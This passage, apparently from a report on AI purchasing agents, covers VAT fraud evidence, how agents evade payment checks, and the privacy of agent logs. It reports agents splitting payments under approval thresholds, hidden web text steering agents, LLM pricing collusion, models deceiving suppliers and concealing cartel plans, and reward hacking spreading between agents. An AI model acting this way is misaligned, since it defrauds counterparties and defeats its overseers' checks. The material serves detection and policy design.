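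Trade statistics offer a better test for Italy. When a French exporter sells to a fraudster in Italy, the exporter reports the sale but the fraudster doesn't report the purchase, so recorded exports exceed recorded imports. After e-invoicing became mandatory in 2019, this gap shrank for ordinary products relative to products for which Italian buyers already paid the VAT directly to the state. A fraudulent seller of those products has no VAT to steal. The change implies that cross-border fraud fell by €2.2–2.6 billion. The Italian finance ministry separately estimated that VAT revenue rose by €1.7–2.1 billion in 2019.

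Italy's platform did not cover cross-border sales in 2019, but it seems to have reduced cross-border fraud anyway, because a fraudster who imports goods still has to sell them in Italy, and those sales need an invoice that the authority receives. This result is encouraging for anyone designing checks on agents, although the trade gap is an indirect measure of fraud, and fraud didn't disappear.

### Matching revenue with new costs

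Businesses pay tax on profit as well as VAT, and profit depends on costs. Ecuador's tax authority learned how much costs matter when it began comparing the revenue firms reported with what their customers, banks and card companies had reported. In 2011 and 2012, it sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms that had reported too little revenue to correct their returns.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that only 10–20% of the notified firms filed a correction. When the notice stated the amount that the authority had calculated, 36% of those that did reported exactly that figure. When it gave no amount, firms added only 36 cents of revenue for each dollar of the discrepancy, which suggests that many were still under-reporting.

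The firms also reported 96 cents of additional costs for each extra dollar of revenue. A firm that reported another $100,000 of sales would typically have claimed another $96,000 of expenses, leaving $4,000 of extra profit. At a tax rate of 25%, it would owe $1,000 more, instead of the $25,000 it would have owed without the new expenses. Firms most often listed these expenses under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify because no other party reports them.

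The notices concerned past years, so the changes can't reflect new business activity. Honest firms might have forgotten some costs along with the revenue, but Carrillo and colleagues doubt that this explains much. Over half of the notices involved discrepancies above $50,000, and the extra costs closely followed the extra revenue whatever the amount.

A firm that automates its checks could repeat Ecuador's mistake. If the Lyon firm's audit program compares every supplier payment with an invoice but accepts "workshop expenses" without one, errors and false claims are most likely to go undetected in the expenses category. An agent that has learned which entries pass may use that category just to finish its task sooner.

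### Invoices for sales that never happened

Firms can also buy false receipts to inflate their costs. In Ecuador, fake companies known as ghost firms issue receipts for goods they never supplied. The client uses a receipt to reduce its VAT and profit tax, while the ghost firm pays no tax on the revenue the receipt shows.

A fake invoice can be well formed. The ghost firm that issues it may have a valid tax number, the invoice number may be the next in the firm's sequence, and the VAT may be correct to the cent. None of these fields depends on whether any goods were shipped. A clearance platform would accept the invoice, and comparing the buyer's and seller's reports would not expose the fraud because the reports would match.

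Suppose the Milan supplier invoices the Lyon firm for €12,000 of parts that don't exist, and both report the sale. The Lyon firm would gain nothing on VAT, since it declares and deducts the same €2,400. But the false cost would reduce its profit tax by €3,000 at France's standard rate of 25%. An auditor would again need the carrier's records to detect the false invoice. Hungary's tax authority uses similar evidence when it compares invoices with its road-freight data.

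*Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) examined six years of Ecuadorian invoices using the tax authority's list of 811 ghost firms. In 2015, 4.7% of potential clients claimed at least one purchase from a firm on the list. On average, those purchases made up 14.1% of the value of all the purchases those clients claimed. Larger firms were more likely to use ghost firms than smaller ones. The real figures are probably higher, because the list includes only ghost firms that the authority found.

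Each fake invoice could look normal, but thousands of them together did not:

| Pattern | Purchases from ghost firms | Same clients' other purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Amount is a multiple of $500 | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Number in December, compared with an average month from January to June | More than double | About 6% higher |
| Amount just below $5,000, including VAT | Strong cluster | No clear cluster |

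The December peak fits firms that work out their profit for the year and then buy enough fake costs to reduce it. The cluster below $5,000 arises because Ecuadorian law requires larger payments to go through the banking system. The ghost firm would then need a traceable account, and the client would have to transfer real money.

R1 gives the Lyon agent a similar reason to keep payments below €5,000. An auditor could easily check the firm's own records for a cluster of payments just under that limit, without knowing why any single payment was €4,900. A cluster would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove anything about one order, because honest suppliers also sell things for €4,900.

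Finding a ghost firm doesn't recover the tax. Its registered owner may be dead or a victim of identity theft, and a new ghost firm can open as soon as the old one closes. In 2016, Ecuador's tax authority therefore wrote to the ghost firms' clients, which had real premises and customers to lose. It sent notices about profit tax to 1,589 companies, listing the amounts in question and asking for corrected returns.

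About a quarter of the notices led to a correction within 90 days. The firms that responded reported $20.6 million in additional tax, or more than $44,000 per firm. Sending the notices cost almost nothing once the authority had identified the ghost firms. Some firms again reported higher costs elsewhere to compensate, but total reported costs still fell by 72 cents for every dollar challenged. These notices worked much better than the earlier ones about revenue. Most still led to no correction within 90 days, so detecting a false invoice does not ensure that the authority collects the tax.

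### Missing traders

In missing-trader fraud, the goods are often real but the seller disappears with the VAT. Suppose a new company in Lyon buys €100,000 of phones from Milan without VAT. It sells them to a French wholesaler for €95,000 plus €19,000 VAT, and receives €114,000. It vanishes before it has to pay the €19,000 to the state. The fraudster has made €14,000 despite selling the phones below cost. If the wholesaler knew nothing about the fraud, it can normally deduct the €19,000, so France bears the loss.

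The directive cites estimates of €40–60 billion for this kind of fraud, out of a total EU VAT gap of €93 billion in 2020. The fraud figures are uncertain because people try to hide the crime, but its estimated size explains why the reform starts with cross-border sales between businesses.

The reform should make such fraud visible sooner. Within days of the Milan seller's report, the French authority could learn that a company with no history had bought €100,000 of phones. If the company didn't report its purchase, the database would also show a mismatch. But a fraudster could report the purchase correctly and still disappear before paying. The early data would then help only if the authority noticed the unusual purchase and visited the company within weeks.

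Even an honest buyer's agent would tend to choose phones at 5% below cost if it looks for the lowest price. Under EU case law, the wholesaler can lose its VAT deduction if it knew or should have known about the fraud, and nobody has settled what an agent "should have known". The buyer's gate could at least send an order to a person when a newly registered supplier offers a price far below the market.

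### What agents can borrow from VAT

Three features of tax reporting would work well for agents, the most important being that the buyer and the seller report the same sale separately. If the Lyon agent records an order for 400 parts and the supplier's agent records 300, software can detect the mismatch without determining which number is right. The method is strongest when the parties have conflicting interests and weaker when one operator controls both agents, which is one way to evade checks.

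Unique invoice numbers also help because all three Lyon instalments belong to one invoice, so the tax authority sees the full €12,000 however the agent divides the payment. The numbers can also help detect double payments, since a retry under a new payment reference would still have the same invoice number. However, an agent could ask the supplier for three invoices of €4,000, each with its own number. The EU's required data don't include an order number that would connect them, so the firm would need its own log to enforce R4.

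A third lesson from Ecuador's notices is to pursue a party that can't easily disappear. An operator can delete an agent and start another within a minute, but the Lyon firm has a workshop, a bank account and a tax number.

Other features of VAT fit agents poorly. An agent isn't a taxable person, and a VAT number belongs to the firm behind the agent. The data that firms must report under the EU reform identify the seller and the customer but have no field for an agent. This causes little trouble for the Lyon order, because the firm is the customer no matter who places the order. It is a problem when nobody can link an agent to a principal, as with a version 1 x402 payment, because the tax authority wouldn't know whom to ask for a return.

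Very small payments are another difficulty. On the $0.007 median payment in Srivastava and Paul's test, 20% VAT would be about a seventh of a cent, so an invoice for each payment would make little sense. The directive allows a summary invoice for all of a customer's purchases in a calendar month, issued within 10 days of the month's end. A firm whose agent bought 30,000 pieces of data in a month at $0.007 each could receive one invoice for $210. The seller would still need to know that all 30,000 payments came from the same customer, and the tax authority would get the information weeks after most of the purchases. Countries may ban summary invoices in sectors prone to fraud.

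Services can be harder to tax than machine parts because no goods cross a border where an inspector could check them. In the EU, VAT on a service sold to a business is generally due where the customer is established. VAT on a digital service sold to a consumer is generally due where the consumer lives, although small sellers may charge their own country's VAT on cross-border sales of up to €10,000 a year. If the Lyon agent runs on a server in Ireland and buys market data from a Spanish company, the VAT is due in France, but the seller may know only the agent's Irish internet address and blockchain account. The seller can't tell whether its customer is a business, or in which country, unless the agent provides its principal's VAT number. A commerce protocol could require that number before the sale.

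From July 2028, or January 2030 at the latest, the EU reform will require platforms for short-term rentals and passenger transport to charge VAT themselves when the host or driver doesn't. Lawmakers could apply the same approach to marketplaces where agents sell data or computing time. The tax authority would then deal with one registered company instead of thousands of small, anonymous sellers. The EU rule covers only those two sectors, though, and when one agent pays another directly, there is no marketplace to collect the tax.

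## How agents and their operators can evade the checks

Some breaches get through even when the rules are clear, the log is sound and the gate works, because a person or an agent has found a way around the checks. The Lyon firm's owner could use the purchasing agent to hide trades from the tax authority. A stranger could plant text on a web page that leads an honest agent to waste the firm's money. The agent could also break a rule on its own because that was the quickest way to restock the workshop. All three are possible without a forged identity, an edited log or a false invoice.

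The payments can look the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A fine may deter the owner, but it does little against a stranger nobody can identify. It changes the agent's behaviour only if the operator (whoever deploys the agent and sets its instructions) responds to the fine.

### Three payments from three agents

Structuring means splitting one transaction into smaller ones to keep each under a threshold. Each of the Lyon agent's three €4,000 payments passes R1, so R4 depends on a running total of payments with the same order number and principal. The gate must match both because order 118 in Lyon is unrelated to order 118 at a firm in Lille.

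Now suppose three agents each make one payment of €4,000. Each agent has its own key and its own mandate, so a gate that keeps one total per agent records three separate totals of €4,000. An agent that divides a large job among several helpers could produce the same pattern without anyone planning it.

| How €12,000 leaves | Total per agent | What links the payments |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one order | €12,000 | Order number and principal |
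| Three agents, one order | €4,000 | Order number and principal, if every agent must state both |
| Three agents, three orders | €4,000 | Principal, supplier and dates |
| Three agents, three companies with one owner | €4,000 | Company ownership records, supplier and dates |

An ID for each running agent, like the one Chan and colleagues proposed, helps an auditor find out which agent paid. Grouping payments by firm requires an identifier that all of the firm's agents share, such as its VAT number. The signed mandate should contain this identifier, and the gate should refuse any payment whose mandate lacks it. Otherwise, an agent could escape the grouping by leaving the identifier out.

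With separate orders, the checker also has to choose a time window. The Lyon payments are 14 days apart, so a seven-day window never contains two of them, while a 30-day window contains all three. The longer window would also flag a workshop that really ran out of parts three times in a month, so it is better to ask the manager about such a group of payments than to refuse payment automatically.

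The firm's own gate can't catch the scheme in the last row of the table if the three companies have separate gates and banks. A network-wide view can help detect such schemes. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, Project Hertha's payment-system data doubled detection accuracy for some laundering schemes that spread over many accounts and banks. But a payment system's operator has no reason to look for breaches of R1, which is one firm's private policy.

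### Trades that leave the record

Grouping also fails when there is no payment to group. The Lyon agent could offer the Milan supplier 40 hours of machining in exchange for €4,000 of parts. EU VAT law treats a barter as two sales, each of which needs an invoice. If neither firm issues an invoice, comparing their records won't reveal the trade, because both sets of books omit it. An auditor would have to notice that the workshop used more parts than its books show it bought. That check isn't possible when agents swap data or computing time, because there is no physical stock to count.

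Credits inside a platform are easier to follow. Suppose the agent buys €5,000 of credits from an online marketplace and spends them with four suppliers. The gate processes only the payment to the marketplace, so it applies R2 to the marketplace and never screens the suppliers. The firm could treat the €5,000 as unexplained until the marketplace reports each purchase, and stop buying credits from marketplaces that don't report.

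Some payment rails have no regulated company in the middle. See and Tan point out that compliance duties still apply when the rail changes. One duty, the "travel rule", requires cryptoasset businesses to pass on details of who is paying whom. But two agents that hold their own wallets can pay each other without such a business. A public blockchain still records the transfer, though privacy coins and mixers, which pool many people's coins, can hide the trail. Hertha's tests didn't cover cryptoassets, so little can be inferred about these payments from its detection rates.

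The firm's bank account still offers some control, because euros have to leave it before an agent can spend them as stablecoins. An auditor can ask what happened to every euro sent to a crypto exchange. This check misses any stablecoins the agent earns by selling something and spends without converting them to euros.

### Text planted for an honest agent

A mandate limits what a hijacked agent can spend, but an attacker can plant text that steers the agent towards a purchase the mandate allows. Suppose text that human visitors don't notice on the Milan supplier's website leads the Lyon agent to choose a €4,000 set of parts when a €2,500 set would do. The supplier is on the list of payees, the amount is in range and the right agent signs. The payment passes R1 to R4, and the firm spends €1,500 more than it needed to.

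Outsiders can also talk an agent into a bad deal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* journalists persuaded an AI agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its whole inventory. A gate with a minimum price for each item would have stopped the gifts but still allowed large discounts down to that minimum.

This anecdote doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Ogunsusi's system missed many simulated hijackings, and a purchase that is merely overpriced is harder to detect than many other things a hijacked agent could do. For the Lyon firm, the most useful checks would compare the order with the workshop's stock and the price with other suppliers' quotes. The log should also keep the pages the agent read. Without them, an auditor can see that the agent chose the expensive set but can't find the text that led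 to that choice.

If someone else altered the supplier's website, the supplier may be a victim too, and a fine could punish the wrong firm. Consumers can also end up paying more when no one has made an agreement or written a malicious instruction. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Affonso on how this happens when platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

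### High prices without an agreement

The Milan supplier and its competitors may also use agents to set their prices. If those agents all keep prices high, each invoice is still genuine and each payment is still lawful, so someone can detect the harm only by comparing many sales.

The idea that software could learn to collude goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The competitive price is the price at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone.

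Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. The researchers ran 21 such markets with each of two prompts. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits came close to monopoly levels with one of them. The result also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

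Fish and colleagues found part of the reason in the agents' written plans. Few sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of the 239 that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such warnings affected prices, they rewound finished runs, inserted one into an agent's plan and started the market again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

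*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers to show why high prices can last. Each unit costs 1.00 to make. The competitive price is 1.33, and the sellers' combined profit is highest at 2.05, where each earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round. If the others then drop to the competitive price, everyone earns about 0.08 a round. The price-cutter is slightly ahead after two rounds, with 0.42 instead of the 0.40 it would have earned at 2.05, but after three rounds it is behind, with 0.50 instead of 0.60.

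Newer experiments have mostly asked whether this survives when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers' goals, data and numbers:

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run, one short-run | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
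| Three long-run | 36% |
| Four long-run | 11% |
| Five long-run | 3% |

If the 22% applied to the Lyon order, about €2,200 of the €12,000 would be overcharge. The table also suggests that having five independent suppliers gives a buyer some protection, but choosing suppliers that use different AI vendors doesn't guarantee it. Lee tested low-priced models from four companies in 11 market combinations, with 20 runs of each. Markets of only Claude or only Gemini agents captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, and DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reduce collusion by itself, and mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of their component models.

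The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round from a full history of rivals' prices. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and updated only periodically moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. An authority that inspects only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

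Some evidence also comes from real markets, although it concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Competition law generally requires an agreement, so high prices that agents reach independently may not be illegal. If a regulator still wants to act, penalties seem to work better than instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested both on pairs of agents that could divide a market between them, with 90 runs for each approach. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without intervention, and adding a written ban to the prompt did not reliably help. When software monitored public market results and applied penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. However, Keppo and colleagues found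 that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so a written ban may work for some models.

### Deception in simulated businesses

Agents that can message each other sometimes explicitly agree to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents were told to maximise profit and given an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels.

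Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has seen similar conduct in Vending-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match competitors' prices, so an auditor who read only the messages would have missed the plan.

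Prices alone can also mislead an auditor. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which three competing models could email each other under pseudonyms. Drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The price data would look like ordinary competition, and the evidence of price fixing would be in the emails. Under EU law, a price-fixing agreement is illegal even if the parties don't keep to it.

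Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the newest models in the series did not collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Matching both sides' records would catch much of this. The supplier can compare an invented price history with its own invoices, and its dispatch records would show goods that the buyer never paid for. A duplicate shipment may be the supplier's own mistake, but the carrier's records would show two deliveries. The false claim about a competing quote is harder to catch, because the supplier has no record to check it against unless it asks for a quote signed by the competitor.

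These were simulations in which the agents' main goal was to make money, and 12 runs are too few for a precise rate. The simulations show what the models can do under commercial pressure, which losses may increase. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the options available for recovering were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. When an agent's account runs low, a firm could lower the agent's spending limits or require more approvals.

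### Cheating that spreads between agents

Firms increasingly run several agents that read each other's work, so one agent's breach can become an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked the code was faulty, and honest code failed it. An agent could report the fault or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

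Some agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. What they found there made a large difference:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat accepted at first, then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

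The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But rejecting a cheat clearly didn't undo the effect of showing it. One sentence could also lead agents to cheat without an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

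The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after an agent other than the planted one first cheated, 30% were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

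Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, yet it deceived suppliers in Vending-Bench. Good conduct on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of good conduct on another. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems, and no one knows whether split payments would spread in the same way.

If they did, the Lyon firm's agents could learn how to avoid R1 from its purchasing log. An agent looking for earlier orders from Milan might find a refused payment of €12,000 followed by three approved payments of €4,000. The firm could keep the full log for auditors and show agents only what they need for the task. The wording of the gate's messages also matters, because "payments under €5,000 don't need approval" resembles the sentence that started the cheating in Vaid's test.

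Honest agents can help if someone acts on their warnings. The technology site tbreak describes a research swarm of 100 agents where a way of submitting fake proofs spread through a shared library. Agents used it to clear the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents warned others, filed complaints or refused to take part, but they could not stop the cheating. In a firm, such a complaint could make the gate hold similar payments until a person reviews them.

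### When a fine deters

The usual way to discourage breaches that checks can't prevent is to punish those that come to light. The basic calculation is:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

A firm that cares only about money obeys if the expected penalty exceeds what it would gain by cheating. Suppose reporting a false cost of €12,000 would save the Lyon firm €3,000 in profit tax. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty, including any repaid tax, must exceed €60,000 to deter it. If better records raise the chance to 30%, a penalty above €10,000 is enough.

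Random audits make detection more likely, and an agent can't avoid them by structuring its payments. If an auditor selects 5% of payments at random and traces each one back to its order, a single €12,000 payment has a 5% chance of being selected. If the agent splits it into three, the chance that the auditor selects at least one part rises to 14%. The agent can't predict which payments the auditor will select, even if it has learned that a gate reacts at €5,000.

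The calculation fails if the agent doesn't take the fine into account. An agent told to keep the workshop in stock loses nothing when the firm pays a €60,000 fine, unless the firm changes the agent or its instructions or limits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested two ways of making the penalty matter to pricing agents. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents averaged 0.57 without any intervention. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits reduced it to 0.08, even though nobody had told them about the penalty.

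That is encouraging, but Garra ran each version only seven times with this prompt, using one model. The agents could also learn not to overcharge more easily than a real firm's agent could, because Garra deducted the average penalty in every round, which made overcharging less profitable immediately. A real fine usually arrives once, perhaps years later, so an agent that learns from last month's profits would treat an undetected breach as a success.

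A fixed fine also works badly against breaches that software can easily repeat. If the fine is €60,000 whether the firm uses one false invoice or ten, using ten raises the gain to €30,000 but raises the expected penalty only to the extent that the extra invoices make detection more likely. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

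The fine must also fall on someone who can pay it and who gained from the breach. If the operator is a shell company with €5,000 in its account, it can lose only €5,000 of a €60,000 fine, and at a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €250. Regulators could require such companies to pay a deposit before their agents may trade. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that raised prices the most earned less than the other models that kept prices high, because they priced a few cents below it. Penalizing only the price leader would leave most of the profit with its competitors.

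Fining the company that makes the agent can solve part of this problem. Suppose 2,000 workshops use the same agent, and it splits refused payments at most of them. If an auditor examines 20 workshops at random, each workshop has only a 1% chance of being audited, but the auditor will almost certainly find the fault. The threat of a fine would therefore give the maker a strong reason to fix the agent.

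## What the records reveal and how to limit it

An auditor would like to have the refused payments, the web pages the agent read and its messages to the supplier. Together, these records also reveal a lot about the firm and the people who work there. For the Milan order, the agent's log could contain entries like these, none of which would appear on a bank statement:

| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
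| Instruction | Stock up before April, because a large customer is moving its orders to us |
| Alternatives considered | Quotes from Turin and Stuttgart, with the reason for rejecting each |
| Negotiating limit | Offer €11,500, accept up to €13,000 |
| Personal message | The manager is in hospital until Friday, so the deputy will approve payments |

The last entry is there because the agent had to identify who could approve a payment. A household's agent, which might order medicine or book a child's therapist, would collect far more information of this kind.

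*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which published agent logs for research on failures, warns that instructions, intermediate reasoning and details of tool calls can expose private or proprietary information. The researchers therefore recorded agents working on prepared tasks instead of real users' requests.

Agents also pass such information on. *AgentLeak* (2026) tested five models in 100 scenarios each. The answers that users saw contained almost no secrets, but the agents sent unfiltered sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Even more sensitive data ended up in the logs, which included the agents' reasoning about secrets they then decided not to share. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that privacy controls have to cover every step of an agent's work, since checking only the final answer would miss most of these leaks.

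### Who could misuse the log

A tax authority that received whole logs to check VAT could also learn who was ill or which political group had ordered leaflets. Even if nobody looks at such details now, a later government could find a new use for them.

The agent's provider could misuse the log without any security breach. If it knows that the Lyon firm will pay up to €13,000, it could sell that information or steer the agent towards suppliers that pay the provider a commission.

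Thieves ignore laws and contracts, but encryption can keep a thief who copies the firm's disk from reading the records. It doesn't keep a provider that holds the key from reading them.

Rivals and suppliers would mainly want the prices. A competitor that knows the firm pays €30 a part can estimate its costs and undercut its bids, and a supplier that knows the €13,000 limit has little reason to accept less. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that shared price data can also help sellers keep prices high.

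### Two breaches at the French tax authority

France's tax authority, the DGFiP, had two serious breaches in 2026. The first was of FICOBA, a register of every bank account in the country. It covers more than 80 million people and 300 million accounts, according to The Record's *Attackers breach France’s national bank account database*. In late January, an intruder began using a civil servant's stolen login to view part of the register. DGFiP's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires (FICOBA)* (2026) estimates that this exposed data on 1.2 million accounts, including account numbers, holders' names and addresses and, in some cases, tax numbers.

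In *Piratage du FICOBA*, Clouet, a member of parliament, warned that criminals could use such details to set up fraudulent direct debits. The government replied that the intruder had access until 13 February and had not exploited a software flaw. The login belonged to an official in another part of the government, which used the register to exchange information between ministries.

The second breach was harder to detect. *Rapport d'incident* (2026), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how an attacker obtained dozens of DGFiP staff logins, probably through spyware on computers that the authority didn't manage. The attacker also broke into another ministry and used that ministry's connection to the government's internal network. The stolen data covered about 353,000 individuals and 252,000 professionals. Neither the DGFiP's monitoring nor ANSSI's detected the theft. The agencies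 learned of it seven weeks later, on 12 August, when the attacker boasted about it on a forum. *Piratage de la DGFiP* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, planned to inspect the authority's premises.

ANSSI blames the attack, which it does not consider sophisticated, on weak login checks, poor separation between networks and gaps in monitoring. Encrypting the stored data would have done little against someone who could log in as an official. The planned remedies include a limit on how many records one login can retrieve, which would have reduced the damage.

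FICOBA lists accounts but not purchases. The EU's planned VAT database will also contain the goods and prices in cross-border sales between businesses, so a similar intruder could learn what the Lyon firm buys and for how much. Adding agents' full logs to such a database would make a breach much worse.

### Data protection and bank secrecy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It doesn't normally cover the price one company pays another for parts, but it covers the manager's name and gives the hospital stay extra protection as health data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) explains that Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and Article 25 requires technical measures to put this into practice. A gate that only has to check whether somebody with authority approved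 a payment shouldn't receive the reason the deputy signed.

Tax authorities have to respect these limits too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Latvian tax authority's demand that a website keep supplying data about people who advertised cars. The court allowed such requests in principle, but only for data that the authority needs for a specific purpose, and for no longer than necessary.

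The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires, while French law requires the Lyon firm to keep its invoices for ten years. The firm can comply with both by storing invoices separately from messages and deleting the hospital message after a few weeks. If it keeps the message's hash, the later links in a hash chain can still be verified. Someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the firm should add a random value to the message before hashing it and delete that value along with the message.

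In the United States, the government can obtain bank records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in these records because they have shared the information with the bank, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that generally requires federal agencies to use a subpoena or another formal request and to notify the customer, but the law doesn't protect companies. Courts have since applied the doctrine to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, after the US tax authority demanded records on more than 14,000 of its customers.

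The doctrine has limits. In 2010, a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails. In 2018, the Supreme Court required one for detailed phone-location records, although it left *Miller* in place. An agent's log combines payment records with private messages, so it isn't obvious which rule would apply if the agent's provider holds the log.

### The dispute over bulk collection

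Privacy advocates such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation reject the reasoning behind the third-party doctrine. They argue that sharing data with a bank isn't much of a choice, because hardly anyone can live without a bank account. They also object to collecting everyone's records to find a few offenders, because governments tend to find new uses for data and large databases attract thieves. Critics of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the US database of securities orders, raised similar objections to its use of investors' personal data.

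Enforcement bodies reply that nobody can know in advance which records will matter. A transfer that looks harmless in March may turn out in June to be part of a laundering chain. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore calls for banks to keep records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual transactions. Tax authorities can add that a missing trader may disappear within weeks, so data that arrives only after a formal investigation is too late.

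The enforcement argument is strong for invoices and payments but much weaker for an agent's reasoning. To check VAT on the Lyon order, the authority needs to know the parties, the goods and the amounts, but not the negotiating limit. The firm could report the invoice routinely and keep the rest of the log, which investigators could request when they have a specific reason. Hashes stored at the bank would reveal any changes made to the log in the meantime.

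### AudAgent's tests of privacy policies

Users also need to know what their own agents do with personal data. AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues' tool that turns privacy policies into formal models, runs on the user's computer and reads the traffic between the agent, the language model and outside tools. It compares each use of personal data with the provider's policy and the user's own rules. In one demonstration, AudAgent flagged the agent's attempt to include a friend's email address in a web search, because the user had forbidden it to share personal email addresses with outside tools. AudAgent can also block such requests.

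A larger test used made-up US Social Security numbers and agents based on four companies' models. The user asked each agent to search the web for leaks of a number and save the number to a file. The researchers also disguised a web-search tool as one that saves files.

| Model | Refused the search tool | Refused the disguised tool | Refused every tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
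| DeepSeek | Yes | Warned the user and asked for confirmation | No |
| Claude | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini | Yes | No | No |

None of the four providers' policies had an explicit rule for Social Security numbers, so the test revealed gaps in the policies rather than breaches. It is debatable whether an agent should refuse to save a user's own number to a file when the user asks. The disguised tool is more worrying because it misled the agent about where the number would go. With a rule that banned collecting or disclosing these numbers, AudAgent blocked all four agents' attempts.

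AudAgent can apply a rule only to data that it recognises. On two test sets of 100 texts each, it found 75% and 52% of the personal data, with a precision of 86% and 64% respectively. It added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task according to the study's table of timings, though the text gives a minimum of 0.29 seconds.

The tool also can't monitor what happens inside a provider's servers. It estimates how long a provider keeps data by checking whether the data reappears in later traffic. If the provider stored the Lyon firm's negotiating limit for years without using it in the agent's work, AudAgent wouldn't detect it.

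### Sharing fewer fields

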